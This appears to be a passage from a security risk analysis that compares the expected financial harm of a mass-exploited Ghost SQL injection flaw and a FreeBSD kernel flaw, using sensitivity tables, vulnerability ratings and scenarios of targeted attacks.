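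The highest estimates are also unlikely, because they require every factor to be at its extreme at once. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, the combined range is about $310,000 to $72 million for Ghost and about $1,500 to $6.7 million for FreeBSD. Using XLab's count raises the bottom of the Ghost range to $380,000, but the two ranges still overlap. If each input range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, there is about a one in ten chance that the FreeBSD flaw has the higher expected harm.

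Part of the difference comes from hindsight, since q is 1 for Ghost only because the attacks happened. But even if attackers were certain to use the FreeBSD flaw, its central estimate would rise only to $1.5 million.

### Which measurement would help most

A sensitivity analysis varies one factor at a time across its range and keeps the others at their central values. The factor that changes the result most is usually the one most worth measuring.

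| Factor changed | H for Ghost | H for FreeBSD |
|---|---|---|
| q | Fixed at 1 | $30,000 to $300,000 |
| N | $2.1 million to $7.1 million | $10,500 to $1.05 million |
| c | $4.2 million to $5.3 million | $21,000 to $525,000 |
| u | $2.5 million to $8.0 million | $42,000 to $189,000 |
| a | $1.7 million to $16.6 million | $21,000 to $525,000 |
| L | $500,000 to $50 million | $10,500 to $1.05 million |

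For the FreeBSD flaw, N and L matter equally, but an internet scan could do more than either row shows because it could measure N and c together. A scanner may be able to check, without triggering the flaw, whether each file server accepts the secure form of login. The high end of the combined range is now about 4,500 times the low end. An accurate scan would reduce that ratio to about 530, while perfect data on losses would reduce it only to about 1,100.

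The scan would be especially useful if it found very few servers. If only 20 in the world were exposed with the module loaded, the expected loss from attacks over the internet would be about $3.6 million, even with the high values for all the other factors. An analyst could then concentrate on servers inside private networks.

For the Ghost flaw, the loss per site is by far the most useful thing to measure. The rows for N, c and u matter less for estimating the harm so far, because XLab has already counted 765 victims. If half as many sites were vulnerable, attackers would have had to compromise twice the share of them to reach that count, and the harm so far would be the same. These factors still matter for estimating how many more sites attackers could reach.

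Researchers could improve the loss estimate by asking a sample of victims about their costs and using traffic data to estimate how many people saw the fake test. The sample should include all the affected universities and larger companies, since a random sample might miss the largest losses.

Future patch rates could also overstate how many sites are safe. A scan of version numbers would count a site as safe once it had the patch, but a key stolen before the update may still work afterwards. CIRCL's *GHSA-W52V-V783-GW97* (2026) shows that by 8 June the advisory recommended replacing keys and reviewing staff accounts as well as updating. XLab also found that one site had removed the attackers' code by 17 May, but another group then inserted its own.

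### Why the harder flaw did less expected harm

The FreeBSD flaw is better evidence of a model's technical skill, because few people can turn a memory error in a kernel into control of the machine. The Ghost flaw is an SQL injection, in which a program lets a visitor's input change a database query. Attackers have exploited this type of mistake for decades.

Expected harm depends much more on how many systems attackers can reach than on how much each victim loses. In the central estimates, the Ghost flaw left about 440 times as many systems vulnerable as the FreeBSD flaw and was 14 times as likely to be used. A FreeBSD victim would lose 40 times as much, and attackers would compromise about three times as large a share of the vulnerable servers, but these differences do not offset the much larger number of vulnerable Ghost systems.

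The Ghost flaw was also easier to exploit on a large scale. Under the rating scheme that CISA uses, both flaws could give an attacker total control, but only the Ghost flaw counted as automatable. MITRE's *Ghost has a SQL Injection in its Content API* (2026) contains that rating, dated 20 February, well before the mass attacks. If CISA's new directive had been in force, a federal agency with an exposed Ghost site would have had three days to patch it, even without evidence of an attack.

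The automation rating correctly indicated which of these two flaws would be more harmful, while the early EPSS figures ranked the Ghost flaw lower, at the 26th percentile compared with the 40th for the FreeBSD flaw in April. Two flaws are too few to show that the rating generally predicts harm better than EPSS does.

The ranking could be different for uplift. Criminals who knew about the Ghost flaw probably didn't need AI to exploit it. Many more of them might need AI to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, so a model that writes working exploits could increase that flaw's harm by a larger percentage. But even if AI doubled the expected harm from the FreeBSD flaw and added only 5% to that from the Ghost flaw, the increase in dollars would be larger for the Ghost flaw ($250,000, compared with $105,000 for the FreeBSD flaw).

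The $5 million also doesn't measure the harm from Claude's discovery of the Ghost flaw. The discovery led to a patch, which protected Ghost(Pro) customers and everyone else who updated in time, but it also gave attackers a hint about where to look. Without the discovery, attackers might have found the flaw themselves and used it while every site was unpatched, or nobody might have found it for years. Estimating the effect of AI would require a probability for each of these outcomes, which the victim count doesn't provide.

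Faster exploitation could have made the outcome worse. If half the sites were still unpatched when the attacks began on day 80, an attack on the first day could have reached at most twice as many sites. With the low estimate for u, it could have reached up to four times as many.

### Would targeted attacks reverse the ranking?

The calculation assumes that attackers scan the internet and compromise whatever they find. A spy agency or a patient ransomware group might instead use the FreeBSD flaw against servers inside a few valuable organisations, after entering their networks some other way. Internet scans would miss those servers, so N would not include them.

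The conditions that limit mass attacks would also matter less. An intruder inside a network can reach file servers that outsiders can't, and may already have stolen an employee's login. Larger organisations are more likely to use Kerberos, so valuable targets may have the module loaded on a larger share of their servers.

If targeted attacks would cause a total loss of T, their expected loss equals the Ghost flaw's when their probability is roughly the Ghost estimate divided by T. The table gives this probability for the central Ghost estimate and for the top of its combined range.

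| Total loss from targeted attacks | Probability needed to match $5 million | Probability needed to match $72 million |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 50% | Not possible |
| $60 million | 8% | Not possible |
| $500 million | 1% | 14% |

An attack that cost three victims $20 million each would therefore reverse the central ranking if its probability were above about 8%. The central estimate of q for the FreeBSD flaw is close to that, but q came from EPSS, which can miss careful attackers with few targets, so the true probability could be higher. It could also be much lower, because the attacker must choose an organisation with the right kind of server and have no easier way to get what they want.

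The Ghost flaw also has valuable targets. XLab found 22 hacked cryptocurrency-related sites, where a fake message could reach people with large sums to steal. It also warned that attackers might use stolen Ghost credentials to enter a victim's other systems. If one such attack cost $20 million, the Ghost total would rise to $25 million. Three $20 million attacks using the FreeBSD flaw would then have to be about 42% likely for their expected cost to match that total.

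Targeted use could therefore reverse the ranking, but only if the FreeBSD flaw gives attackers access to much more valuable victims than the Ghost flaw does. An internet scan can't show whether it does. The most useful evidence would be inventories from organisations such as banks, universities and government agencies, listing how many internal FreeBSD file servers had the module loaded and what data they held.
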